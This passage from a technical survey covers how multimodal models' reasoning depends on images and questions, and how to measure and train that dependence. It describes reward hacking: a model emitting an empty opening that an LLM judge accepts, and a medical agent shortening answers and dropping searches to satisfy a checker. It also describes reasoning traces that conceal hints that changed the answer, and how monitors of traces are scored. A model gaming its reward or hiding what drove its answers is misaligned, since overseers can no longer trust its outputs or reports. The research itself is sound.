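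In one case the traces certainly did not depend on the image. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions it outperformed all the leading image-reading models they tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The researchers found its explanations comparable to the reference explanations and sometimes indistinguishable from them. Any information about an X-ray in those explanations could only have come from clues in the wording of the question.

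The effect of removing an image also depends on whether the prompt says it is missing. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried than when they removed the image without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23, better in five and equally well in two. They suggest that a model that behaves as if it had an image uses patterns in the question that it doesn't use when openly guessing. The added sentence also asked the model to write down its reasons, so the two prompts differed in more than whether they mentioned the missing image.

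To get a fairer benchmark, the researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This eliminated about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent, which is below chance. Some questions were probably removed because of lucky guesses, since three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate 49 percent of questions. The remaining questions are also more likely to have wording that points to a wrong answer. The method can be used to rank models on these questions, but not to identify which questions require the image.

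### Looking inside a model that has the image

A model that receives an image may still answer from the text, and its output alone may not reveal this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes the input. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a response from these numbers.

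A probe needs labeled examples, so the researchers ran each question with and without its image. They labeled the response with the image "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words. They counted the wording as similar if the cosine similarity between the two responses' word counts was above 0.7, where 1 means identical proportions of words. They labeled the response with the image "non-mirage-like" if the response without it expressed uncertainty about the missing picture or stated that the model could not answer. They set aside most other cases as ambiguous.

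To keep the probes from relying on a question's topic, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four ways and looked for pairs of wordings that received opposite labels. Both wordings in a pair ask the same thing about the same image. As a baseline, they also trained a classifier on only the words of the responses. The table shows accuracies for probes trained on these pairs, where chance is 50 percent. VQA-RAD contains questions about radiology images, and MedXpertQA contains difficult medical questions.

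| Model and benchmark | Text baseline | Probe with image | Probe on the difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 (2 billion), VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL (32 billion), VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

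The probes with the image always beat the text baseline, but often only slightly. Probes on individual attention components reached 81 percent for Qwen3-VL on VQA-RAD. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of many components by its accuracy on the test data.

The main weakness is that the labels can be wrong about whether a model used the image. A model can examine an X-ray carefully, find nothing wrong, and write the same reply it would have guessed without the X-ray. That response would count as mirage-like even though the model used the image. On yes-or-no questions, two unrelated answers agree about half the time by chance. The "non-mirage-like" label depends only on what the model wrote without the image, so it can also be given to a model that admits when an image is missing but neglects the image when it has one.

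The label also makes the last column hard to interpret. Those probes use the difference between the activations with and without the image, and the response without the image determines the label. So the probes could reach high accuracy by detecting that the model was about to respond that it had no image. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and their results correlational.

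They also propose that mirages have two causes. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text, and in the other it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. Part of their evidence is a score for how much the question's text raises the probability of the correct answer:

log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

This score is the same kind of difference as in cross-scoring, but it measures the link from question to answer. For the Ovis model, it averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question made the correct answer less probable. The researchers infer that mirages on VQA-RAD come from imagined images, because the text helps so little. But the score could also be low because the question misleads the model into the same wrong answer with and without the image. The researchers present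 the two causes as a hypothesis.

### Measuring one token at a time

Comparing whole responses cannot show which parts of a trace depend on the image. A finer method keeps the trace fixed and compares the model's predictions for each next token. The program runs the model over the finished trace twice, once with the true image and once with a masked or missing one. The question and all earlier tokens are the same in both runs. A token position's visual dependency is the KL divergence between the two predictions:

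S_t = D( p(· | image, question, earlier tokens) ‖ p(· | no image, question, earlier tokens) )

Suppose an image shows a red circle, and the model describes it in two tokens, a shape and a color. The probabilities below are invented, and the divergences are in nats.

| Token | With the image | Without it | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | circle 0.9, square 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Color, after "circle" | red 0.8, blue 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.19 |
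| Color, after "square" | red 0.5, blue 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

If the model writes "circle red", the two positions score 0.37 and 0.19. If it repeats "circle" later in the trace, the repetition will score close to zero, because the model can copy it from the text without the image. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a step is unrelated to the image. Visual dependency declines over long traces, which some researchers call visual forgetting, and this may be partly because later steps can use a good description written earlier.

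Programs often replace the full divergence with an estimate that uses only the token the model actually wrote. *PEAR* (2026), a method for training vision-language models, divides that token's probability without the image by its probability with the image. Call this ratio ρ. The usual low-variance estimate is

ρ − 1 − ln ρ

For "circle", ρ is 0.5/0.9 and the estimate is 0.14. For "square", ρ is 0.5/0.1 and the estimate is 2.39. The average is correct, since 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 2.39 is 0.37. But the estimate for the misreading is 17 times as high as the estimate for the correct reading, because the image made "square" much less probable. A high estimate on a single token therefore shows that the image changed the prediction, but the image may not support what the model wrote.

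### A few tokens carry most of the dependence

Cho, Park and Park (2026), in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, measured visual dependency in traces for geometry problems with diagrams. They selected the top 3 percent of tokens in each trace, rounding up, which gave 33,180 of 1,050,423 reasoning tokens, or 3.2 percent. These tokens accounted for 74.1 percent of the total score. On average, a selected token scored almost 90 times as high as an unselected one.

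The sampled estimate probably exaggerates this concentration. In the example, "square" appears 10 percent of the time but contributes 65 percent of the average score for that position. So even if every position in a trace had the same true divergence, a small share of the tokens would appear to account for most of the total. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position would avoid this distortion.

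A second test suggests that the selected tokens do matter. Cho and colleagues removed the image and gave the model written answers to short questions about the diagram, such as the length marked on a side. They then changed those answers, for example by adding 1 to a length or replacing "yes" with "no". This affected predictions at the selected tokens more than 17 times as much as at the other tokens.

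The high-scoring tokens are also ones that plausibly depend on the image. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) found in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning* that they were mostly numbers, geometric terms and logical connectives. In *Not All Tokens See Equally*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mark the words that nobody could infer without the image, and those words had higher dependency than the rest. In image captions, words for objects in the picture scored higher on average than words for invented objects.

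Visual dependency and entropy measure different things. Once a model has read "25" from a diagram, it may be almost certain of the next token, so entropy there is low even though visual dependency is high. High dependency also doesn't guarantee a correct reading. In *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, Zhang and Liao (2026) compared 5,995 correct and 6,805 incorrect traces from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. As visual dependency rose, entropy fell in the correct traces but stayed high in the incorrect ones, which suggests that the image affected the prediction there without settling what the model should write.

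They then found that about 7.6 percent of the tokens in the incorrect traces had a combination of entropy and visual dependency that was very unusual for correct traces. Annotators examined 200 of these tokens and attributed 68.5 percent to misreading the image and 18.8 percent to faulty reasoning about something the model had read correctly. The tokens mostly combined unusually high entropy with normal or high visual dependency. Many of the errors therefore occurred where the image was influencing the model.

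### Training on the tokens that depend on the image

Ordinary outcome training gives every token in a trace the same advantage, whether the token is a measurement from the diagram or the word "therefore". Huang and colleagues' method, VPPO, instead updates the model only on the 40 percent of tokens in each trace with the highest visual dependency. It also multiplies the trace's advantage by a factor that rises with its average dependency, starting at 0.9 for the least dependent trace in the batch.

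VPPO's factor multiplies negative advantages as well as positive ones, so a wrong answer with high dependency gets a larger penalty than one with low dependency. The method directs learning toward traces and tokens that the image influenced, but it does not reward dependency itself. The reward still determines whether the model should produce more or less of those traces and tokens.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models on a varied set of about 39,000 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.5 percent accuracy on eight benchmarks when trained with VPPO, compared with 55.0 percent with DAPO. Selecting tokens by dependency, without changing the traces' advantages, gave 57.1 percent. Selecting by entropy gave at most 56.0 percent. Selecting 40 percent of tokens at random gave 54.8 percent, so the choice of tokens mattered and updating on fewer tokens brought no gain by itself.

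Later methods vary the weights. In PGPO, Ye and colleagues score each token by comparing the true image with no image, compress each score S to ln(1 + S), and rescale the results from 0 to 1 within each trace. Tokens below 0.4 get less weight and tokens above it get more, while the total weight stays the same. PGPO runs the model a second time over each trace, which added about 11 percent to training time. Giving DAPO the same extra time improved its average by only 0.09 points.

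The gains are smaller in a comparison by Cho and colleagues, who retrained the earlier methods on 2,101 geometry problems and tested them on seven benchmarks. Their own method, MSPO, uses short questions about what the diagram shows to train the part of the model that processes images, and uses final answers to train the rest. The averages below, in percent, come from different sets of benchmarks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

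| Experiment | DAPO | VPPO | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 7 billion | 55.0 | 57.5 | |
| Huang and colleagues, 32 billion | 63.5 | 64.6 | |
| Ye and colleagues, 3 billion | 43.8 | 45.3 | 46.0 (PGPO) |
| Ye and colleagues, 7 billion | 52.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 (PGPO) |
| Cho and colleagues, 3 billion | 35.2 | 35.4 | 37.2 (MSPO) |
| Cho and colleagues, 7 billion | 42.0 | 42.0 | 44.0 (MSPO) |

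In Cho and colleagues' runs, VPPO also barely improved on ordinary GRPO, which averaged 35.2 and 42.0 percent. They trained for only 16 updates and changed a small set of added parameters, so VPPO may have needed longer training to help. But their best results came from rewarding correct readings of the image, and visual dependency cannot identify which readings are correct.

*Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewards visual dependency directly. Their method selects the most uncertain tokens in a trace and adds a bonus that grows with the divergence over the tokens that follow. They report gains over strong baselines with several models. A direct bonus is easier to exploit than VPPO's weights, because a model could increase the bonus by writing differently whenever any image is present, even if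 the text is unrelated to the image's content.

These experiments also show that entropy can rise sharply and traces can degenerate without an entropy bonus. Huang and colleagues used neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty toward a reference model, yet their DAPO agent's entropy surged and its text turned into gibberish. They had to add a small entropy penalty to prevent this. Ye and colleagues saw a similar late collapse with DAPO but not with PGPO, which used no entropy penalty. Gibberish is, however, a more obvious failure than template collapse.

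### From tokens to mutual information

The token divergences add up to the divergence for the whole trace. Write p_v for the distribution of traces the model writes for image v, and r for its distribution without an image, with the question held fixed in both. A trace's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio p_v/r is a sum with one term per token. Averaging over traces sampled with the image gives

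D(p_v ‖ r) = average of Σ_t S_t

In the two-token example, the shape contributes 0.37 nats. The color contributes 0.19 nats after "circle", which the model writes 90 percent of the time, and nothing after "square", so the total is 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.54 nats. Computing the divergence directly from the probabilities of the four possible descriptions gives the same number.

Mutual information compares each image's traces with the pool of traces for all the images, not with traces written without an image. Let p̄ be that pool, the average of p_v over images. For any trace z,

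log [p_v(z)/r(z)] = log [p_v(z)/p̄(z)] + log [p̄(z)/r(z)]

Averaging both sides over images and over the traces sampled for them gives

average of D(p_v ‖ r) = I(V;Z) + D(p̄ ‖ r)

where V is the image and Z the trace. The last term is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. The average score against a fixed no-image reference is therefore an upper bound on mutual information. It is exact only if the model without an image writes the same mixture of traces as it does across all the images.

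Suppose a second image, as common as the first, shows a square, and the model calls it a circle 10 percent of the time. The mutual information between the image and the shape named in the trace is 0.37 nats. If the model writes "circle" half the time without an image, the average score is also 0.37. If it writes "circle" 80 percent of the time without an image, the average score rises to 0.59, although the traces written with images haven't changed. The extra 0.22 comes from the model's bias toward "circle" when it has no image.

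The extra term can account for the whole score. Suppose a model opens with a certain stock phrase 99 percent of the time when it has any image and 1 percent of the time when it has none. If the rest of its traces never vary with the image, the average score is 4.5 nats, but the mutual information is zero. A high average score against a fixed reference may therefore only show that the model writes differently when it has no image, though a low one is good evidence that traces hardly depend on the image. Cross-scoring can instead understate the dependence, because its whole-trace score is a lower bound on the mutual information and cannot exceed log P.

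The formula also requires a set of possible images for each question. Many benchmarks pair each question with a single image. The question then identifies the image, so the mutual information between image and trace given the question is zero, and the entire score comes from the extra term. The score still measures how much that image changed the predictions, but not how the traces would vary across other images. A question such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia is more useful because researchers can ask it about thousands of X-rays.

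Gong and colleagues face the same problem in their theory. Their ideal reference averages the model's predictions over all images compatible with the text so far, which would remove most of the excess. Nobody can compute that average during training, so their method instead uses the model's predictions with the image masked.

### Masked and missing images

The upper bound requires the reference to be the same for every image. A partly masked image breaks this condition because the visible part still depends on the original. VPPO divides the image into 14-by-14-pixel squares and blackens each with probability 0.5. Zhang and Liao mask 60 percent of the squares. A number that fits within one square stays visible in half of VPPO's masked images, and an object that covers ten squares disappears completely in only about one in a thousand.

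If two diagrams, one marked 50 and the other 60, are equally common and a model always writes the correct number, the mutual information between the diagram and the number it writes is 0.69 nats. If the mask hides the number half the time, and the model guesses between 50 and 60 when it is hidden, the average score is 0.35 nats. The score is lower than the mutual information because half the masked images still show the number.

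If the model made the best possible predictions from the visible squares, the score would equal the information that only the hidden squares provide. Real models fall short of this when the image is damaged, and their errors add an extra term like the one for a fixed reference. A score from partial masking can therefore be higher or lower than the mutual information. This matters more for reporting how much a model's reasoning depends on its images than for training, where the program only has to find the more dependent tokens.

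Removing the whole image restores the upper bound, as long as the prompt without it is the same for every image. But models are rarely given a picture with half its squares blackened, or a question about a picture that isn't there, so they may react to the strangeness of the input as well as to the lost information. In the token-by-token method, the model must also continue text that describes a picture it doesn't have. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 answered differently when told that the image was missing, so the prompt's wording matters too. Each fixed version of the prompt gives a valid upper bound, so researchers could try several and keep the lowest average.

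Another option is to replace the image with a different real one, chosen at random from images that suit the same question, so that the model still receives a familiar kind of input. Because the choice doesn't depend on the true image, the average score is still an upper bound on mutual information. Scoring each trace with the true image and with each of several such replacements is cross-scoring again, which gives the lower bound.

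## When the same empty opening earns reward on every question

Reasoning can also become disconnected from the question because the reward favors text that ignores the question. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a model learned to announce that it was about to solve the problem and then stop. The language model grading these responses marked most of them correct.

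### The collapsed run

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, sampling four responses per question. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, received the question, the response and a reference answer. It gave a reward of 1 if it decided that the response matched the reference and 0 if not. Developers use such judges when the same answer can take many forms that simple software can't compare.

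During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the model moved far from its starting point. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions. For 94.3 percent of them, its response was the same opening phrase, and nearly all the rest were variations on the same announcement. The judge still marked about 90 percent of the responses correct.

The published percentages imply that the responses had an entropy of about half a bit. Mutual information can't exceed that, so the responses carried at most about half a bit of information about the question, whereas identifying one of 5,000 questions takes 12.3 bits. This is low-entropy collapse, but someone watching only the reward would have thought the run was successful.

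### Why the reward favored it

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines a hack as an incorrect response that the verifier accepts. Let g be the probability that the model answers a question correctly and h the probability that it produces a hack. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the expected reward is

g + h

The training objective depends only on this sum. A model that solves 60 percent of questions by reasoning earns 0.6 on average. If it stops reasoning and writes an opening that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time, it earns 0.9, even though g has fallen to zero. Zhao and colleagues' run counts as reward hacking because nearly all of its final reward came from h.

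A hack that ignores the question is probably also easier to learn. Every reward for a universal opening makes the same few tokens more probable on all questions, whereas the solution to one question helps little with the next.

By contrast, the reward does not rise in the collapse that Wang and colleagues attribute to low reward variance. Low variance alone can't distinguish the two failures. If the main opening was as common during the last training steps as in the later test, and the judge was consistent, then all four responses were identical and earned equal rewards on at least 79 percent of questions. A model that has mastered its task also earns high rewards with little variance, so monitoring requires the average reward and an independent check of correctness in addition to the variance.

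Filtering prompts by reward variance would probably not have prevented this hack. When the opening first appears, it earns a reward of 1 while failed attempts at a solution earn 0. The variance on those prompts is high, so the filter would keep them and drop them only once nearly all responses used the opening.

The judge can also change during training. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how a model that grades its own responses can drift toward approving almost everything. Its reward then rises even if its responses stay the same, and it loses the differences in reward that it could learn from.

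### Repairing the judge

Zhao and colleagues tested judges on ten short texts that contained no solution, across five sets of questions. GPT-4o accepted them 14.6 percent of the time on average, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4 percent and OpenAI's o1 6.0 percent. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 66.8 percent, far more than the 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution rather than with the response.

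Removing the question from the judge's prompt gave this explanation some support. On grade-school math, the large Qwen model's acceptance rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers are equivalent, it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent.

The researchers' main fix was to train a better judge. They started with 160,000 graded responses from an earlier project. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labeled these sentences incorrect. The table shows how often judges accepted the ten empty texts and how accurately they graded ordinary responses in the public benchmark VerifyBench.

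| Judge | Empty texts accepted, average | Highest rate for one text on one question set | VerifyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.05% |
| 7 billion, trained on the original 160,000 | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.00% |
| 7 billion, trained on all 180,000 | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.45% |
| 32 billion, trained on all 180,000 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.15% |

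The repair worked on texts outside the training data and reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. Much of the improvement in the 7-billion-parameter judge had already come from the original examples, perhaps helped by a different grading prompt. The test used fixed texts, but a model in training keeps producing new ones, so a low acceptance rate on this test doesn't rule out other hacks.

Some of the added sentences were specific to their questions. One began by describing the task as finding a man's annual insurance premium. Cross-scoring could match that sentence to its prompt, but the sentence contains no solution. The added examples therefore train the judge to check for an answer, which is stricter than checking for relevance to the question.

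Evidence about the judges of 2026 is less direct. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks, using various judges to grade responses against lists of criteria. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, as the judge scored on average within about 0.01 of those trained with the best judge. But when Qwen3 8B was the judge, training collapsed and scores fell below those of the untrained model. On the hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed about equally well with stronger reference models (F1 of about 0.76). The researchers don't identify the cause of the collapse, so the result shows that judge-based training can still fail badly, but not that the newest judges accept empty openings.

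### A checker for medical answers

A response can still depend on the question when a model hacks its reward. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search medical literature and answer questions. A checker compared each claim in the answer with the retrieved evidence. Supported claims raised the reward, contradicted ones lowered it and neutral ones had no effect.

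One checker labeled at least 97 percent of claims neutral, so its part of the reward was almost constant. The researchers say this left no training signal, but their formula also rewarded similarity to a reference answer. The agent improved from 0.538 to 0.599 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to doctors' answers. So an almost constant checker doesn't have to cause collapse if another part of the reward still varies.

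With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, average answer length fell from 394 to 130 characters, since an answer with fewer claims gives the evidence less to contradict. A penalty for very short answers raised the average to 216, but the agent then stopped searching in 98 percent of cases. A bonus for searching fixed that, but the agent later began answering in Chinese, which the researchers attribute to the checker's English-only prompt.

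The checker found support for 86.1 percent of this agent's claims, compared with 54.0 percent for an agent trained with a small medical classifier. But their BERTScores were 0.591 and 0.600, a difference that could be noise because each agent was trained only once. The published example of a shortened answer still addressed its question, but the agent no longer retrieved or used evidence. A test that changed only the question could miss this failure.

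### Pairing responses with the wrong question

To test whether a reward depends on the question, one can pair each response with a different question and score it again. If the average reward stays high, the reward doesn't require responses to fit their questions.

When the judge uses a reference answer, the tester has to change the question and the reference together. Suppose a judge ignores the response and only checks the reference against its own solution to the question. If the tester changes only the question, the reference no longer matches that solution and the judge outputs "no". The reward drops, so the judge wrongly appears to have detected that the response didn't fit the new question. If the tester changes both, the judge still accepts the response, which exposes the fault.

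With numerical scores, some questions may also receive higher scores whatever the response. The score for question x and response y can be written as

r(x,y) = c(x) + d(y) + e(x,y)

where c depends only on the question, d only on the response, and e on how well they fit. For two questions and their responses, adding the two matched scores and subtracting the two mismatched ones cancels c and d:

r(x₁,y₁) + r(x₂,y₂) − r(x₁,y₂) − r(x₂,y₁)

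Suppose the matched scores are 8 for response 1 on question 1 and 5 for response 2 on question 2. When the responses are swapped, response 1 scores 6 on question 2 and response 2 scores 7 on question 1. Response 1 seems to lose 2 points for being off topic, but response 2 gains 2 points from the same swap. The total is 8 + 5 − 7 − 6 = 0, so the scores don't depend on fit.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) presents a set of tests for reward models, which are trained to score responses. The tests include rescoring each response under wrong prompts, a generic instruction, and three paraphrases of its own prompt. The paraphrases are a useful control because if a score changes as much under a paraphrase as under a wrong prompt, the change reflects the prompt's wording rather than its meaning.

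A randomly chosen question is often easy to rule out by its topic. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes a harder version. A language model slightly rewrites a prompt, and the responses to the rewritten prompt serve as wrong answers to the original. A reward model has to use the details of the original prompt to reject them.

The check needs responses from the current stage of training, because a judge can pass it on ordinary solutions and still accept an empty opening. Similarly, the large Qwen judge was 94.3 percent accurate on VerifyBench but often accepted empty texts. Once nearly all responses are the same, swapping them changes almost nothing, so the reward can't drop much even with a strict judge. The warning sign is a reward that stays high after the swap, because a strict judge would give those responses a low reward on every question.

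### How much of the reward comes from the response alone

Reward models trained on human preferences can have a similar weakness. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced prompts with others from the same dataset and measured the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. For the 8-billion-parameter reward model they tested, the gaps stayed centered near their original values. Standard training allows this because each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt, so the model can learn which response to prefer without using the prompt.

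They split each gap into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. Write Δr(x) for the gap under prompt x. The prompt-free part is the number b for which

average over x of σ(Δr(x) − b) = 1/2

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns a gap into the probability of preferring the first response. A program finds b by binary search. If the gap is 3 under the true prompt and 2, 2 and 1 under three others with equal weight, b is 2. Only 1 point of the original gap then depends on the prompt. Averaging probabilities keeps one extreme gap from outweighing many small ones.

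The full method weights each prompt by how likely it is to have produced the two responses. If only the true prompt could have produced them, the method counts the whole gap as prompt-free, even if the reward model relied on the prompt. Equal weights would therefore be better for diagnosis. Mao and colleagues use the split to prioritize training pairs with small prompt-free gaps. This raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 72 to 82 percent for a Llama model and from 66 to 75 percent for a Mistral model.

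Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, instead train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. They add the reconstruction error to the reward model's training, so that it gives higher scores to responses that allow the prompt to be recovered. In one test, the ordinary reward model scored an on-topic response above an off-topic one 50.0 percent of the time, which is chance, and the modified model did so 64.2 percent of the time. Overall RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2 to 86.8 percent, but accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7 to 88.2 percent, which the researchers explain by noting that a proper refusal can look off-topic. Choosing responses by the decoder's error alone matched the human preference only 48.7 percent of the time, so the decoder can't replace a judgment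 of quality.

A simpler reward for relevance failed in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), which studies a reward that checks whether a response meets constraints but not whether it fits the request. Adding a bonus for the response's average token probability given the request created a new hack, in which responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive. Their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The bonus resembles cross-scoring's matched score without the marginal score. Repetitive text is easy to predict after almost any request, so subtracting the response's probability under other requests would probably remove much of the advantage of repetition.

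## Changing the question and comparing the reasoning

Removing an image changes the prompt drastically. Smaller edits, such as changing one number, one name or the order of two items, can show which details of a question the reasoning depends on.

### Separating the edit from chance

Traces vary even when the prompt stays the same, so a difference between one trace before an edit and one after it is weak evidence that the edit caused the change. Researchers need to collect several traces for each version of the prompt and check whether traces differ more between versions than within one.

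Let d measure how different two traces are. For example, d could be 0 if both traces use the same method and 1 if they don't. For an original prompt x and an edited prompt x′, a simple measure of the edit's effect is

effect = d(x, x′) − ½ · [d(x, x) + d(x′, x′)]

where d(x, x′) is the average difference between a trace for x and a trace for x′, and the other two terms are the average differences between two separate traces for the same prompt. Statisticians call twice this quantity the energy distance.

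Suppose a model solves a word problem by algebra half the time and by trial and error the other half. Rewording the problem doesn't change this split, but changing a number makes the model use algebra 90 percent of the time.

| Edit | Original against edited | Original, repeated | Edited, repeated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| New number | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

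In both cases, a trace from before the edit and one from after it use different methods half the time. The repeated samples show that the new wording had no effect, but someone who compared only these before-and-after pairs would conclude that the two edits had the same effect.

In a small sample, the estimated effect is rarely exactly zero, even if the edit does nothing. A permutation test can show whether the estimate is larger than chance would produce. The test pools all the traces, splits them randomly into two groups, recalculates the effect, and repeats this many times. If random splits often produce an effect as large as the real one, the result is weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

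The choice of d also limits what the test can detect. If d compares only methods, the test will show no effect when a model correctly carries a new number through the same algebra, even though its trace depends on the number.

Many published tests avoid this choice by counting how often a particular behavior occurs. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for unexpected behavior in other models and edit prompts to find the cause. For their evaluation, they sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed it by at most 15. For a behavior that occurs half the time, the standard error of such a difference is about 13 points, so chance would almost never produce a change of 50.

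Another approach is greedy decoding, which removes random variation between runs by always picking the most probable token. A trivial edit to the question can still produce a different trace, so a greedy comparison needs a control, such as an equally small edit that should make no difference.

### Edits that should matter and edits that should not

Changing seven apples to nine in a question should change the arithmetic in the trace, but changing the buyer's name from Maria to Tom should not. A model that writes the same arithmetic for seven and nine apples responds too little to the question, and one that calculates differently for Tom and Maria responds too much. Mutual information counts any response to the prompt as dependence, so responding too much can raise it.

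A single average across all edits may not show whether a model ignores relevant edits or reacts to irrelevant ones. Suppose one model changes its reasoning after 90 percent of relevant edits and 10 percent of irrelevant ones, while another does so after half of each. With equal numbers of both kinds of edit, both models average 50 percent, but only the first responds more often to relevant edits than to irrelevant ones.

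One of Karvonen and colleagues' cases shows a model responding too much to parameter names. They asked Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, to explain a script containing a function that multiplies a random fraction by its first parameter, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The script called the parameters "max" and "min", and the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the function does, only one of 30 responses was wrong. The model produced no separate reasoning trace, so this is evidence about its explanations, but the same test would work on traces.

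### Hints that change the answer

The best-known prompt swap adds a hint. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added text that favored a particular answer. The models chose that answer more often, but their explanations didn't mention the added text. Chen and colleagues extended the test to models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question but used the hint anyway. Reasoning models may disclose hints more often than other models, however. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarizes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, although the comparison covered only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree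 with the user.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then added a hint pointing to a different option, chosen at random. The hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favored that option, a line of metadata containing the answer, or black squares marking the option. They kept only cases where the model switched to the hinted option, and used a judge model to check whether the trace acknowledged the hint. In every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80 percent of the traces failed to acknowledge it. For two larger models, one of them a reasoning model, the figure was as low as 65 percent on one question set.

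The test needs the switch because a model may give the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) deliberately uses the correct answer as the hint. A wrong hint rarely matches the answer the model would have given anyway, so someone who knew the hint could usually tell from the answer alone that the model had followed it. With a correct hint, they would need evidence from the trace.

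A single switch can also be luck. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, an ICML 2026 paper, Guan, Wang and colleagues instead use rates. Their intervention tests compare how often a target answer occurs with and without an added cue, and a monitor reads the trace for evidence that the cue influenced the answer. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, explain the calculation. If the target answer occurs at rate p₁ with the cue and p₀ without it, the cue must have caused at least this share of the target answers:

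R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Guan and colleagues calculate the monitor's sensitivity by dividing its detection rate among target answers by R and capping the result at 1. If a cue raises the target answer from 20 to 50 percent of responses, R is 0.6. If the monitor detects the cue's influence in 45 percent of the traces that lead to the target answer, its sensitivity is 0.45/0.6, or 0.75. The full score also penalizes false alarms.

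This sensitivity figure is generous, because it assumes that every detection concerns an answer the cue really caused. A trace may discuss the cue even though the model would have given the same answer without it. Fu and colleagues prove that the figure is an upper bound on how often the monitor catches answers caused by the cue, and that the lower bound is

(detection rate + R − 1) / R

or zero if this is negative. In the example, the lower bound is 0.05/0.6, or about 8 percent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 8 to 75 percent. More samples won't narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same attempt both with and without the cue. The two bounds meet if the target answer never occurs without the cue.

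The choice of bound can reverse a conclusion. After one kind of training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's score on logic problems with answer cues rose by 12.45 points when Fu and colleagues used the upper bound and fell by 6.22 points when they used the lower one. Guan and colleagues derived equivalent bounds in an October 2026 research note.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

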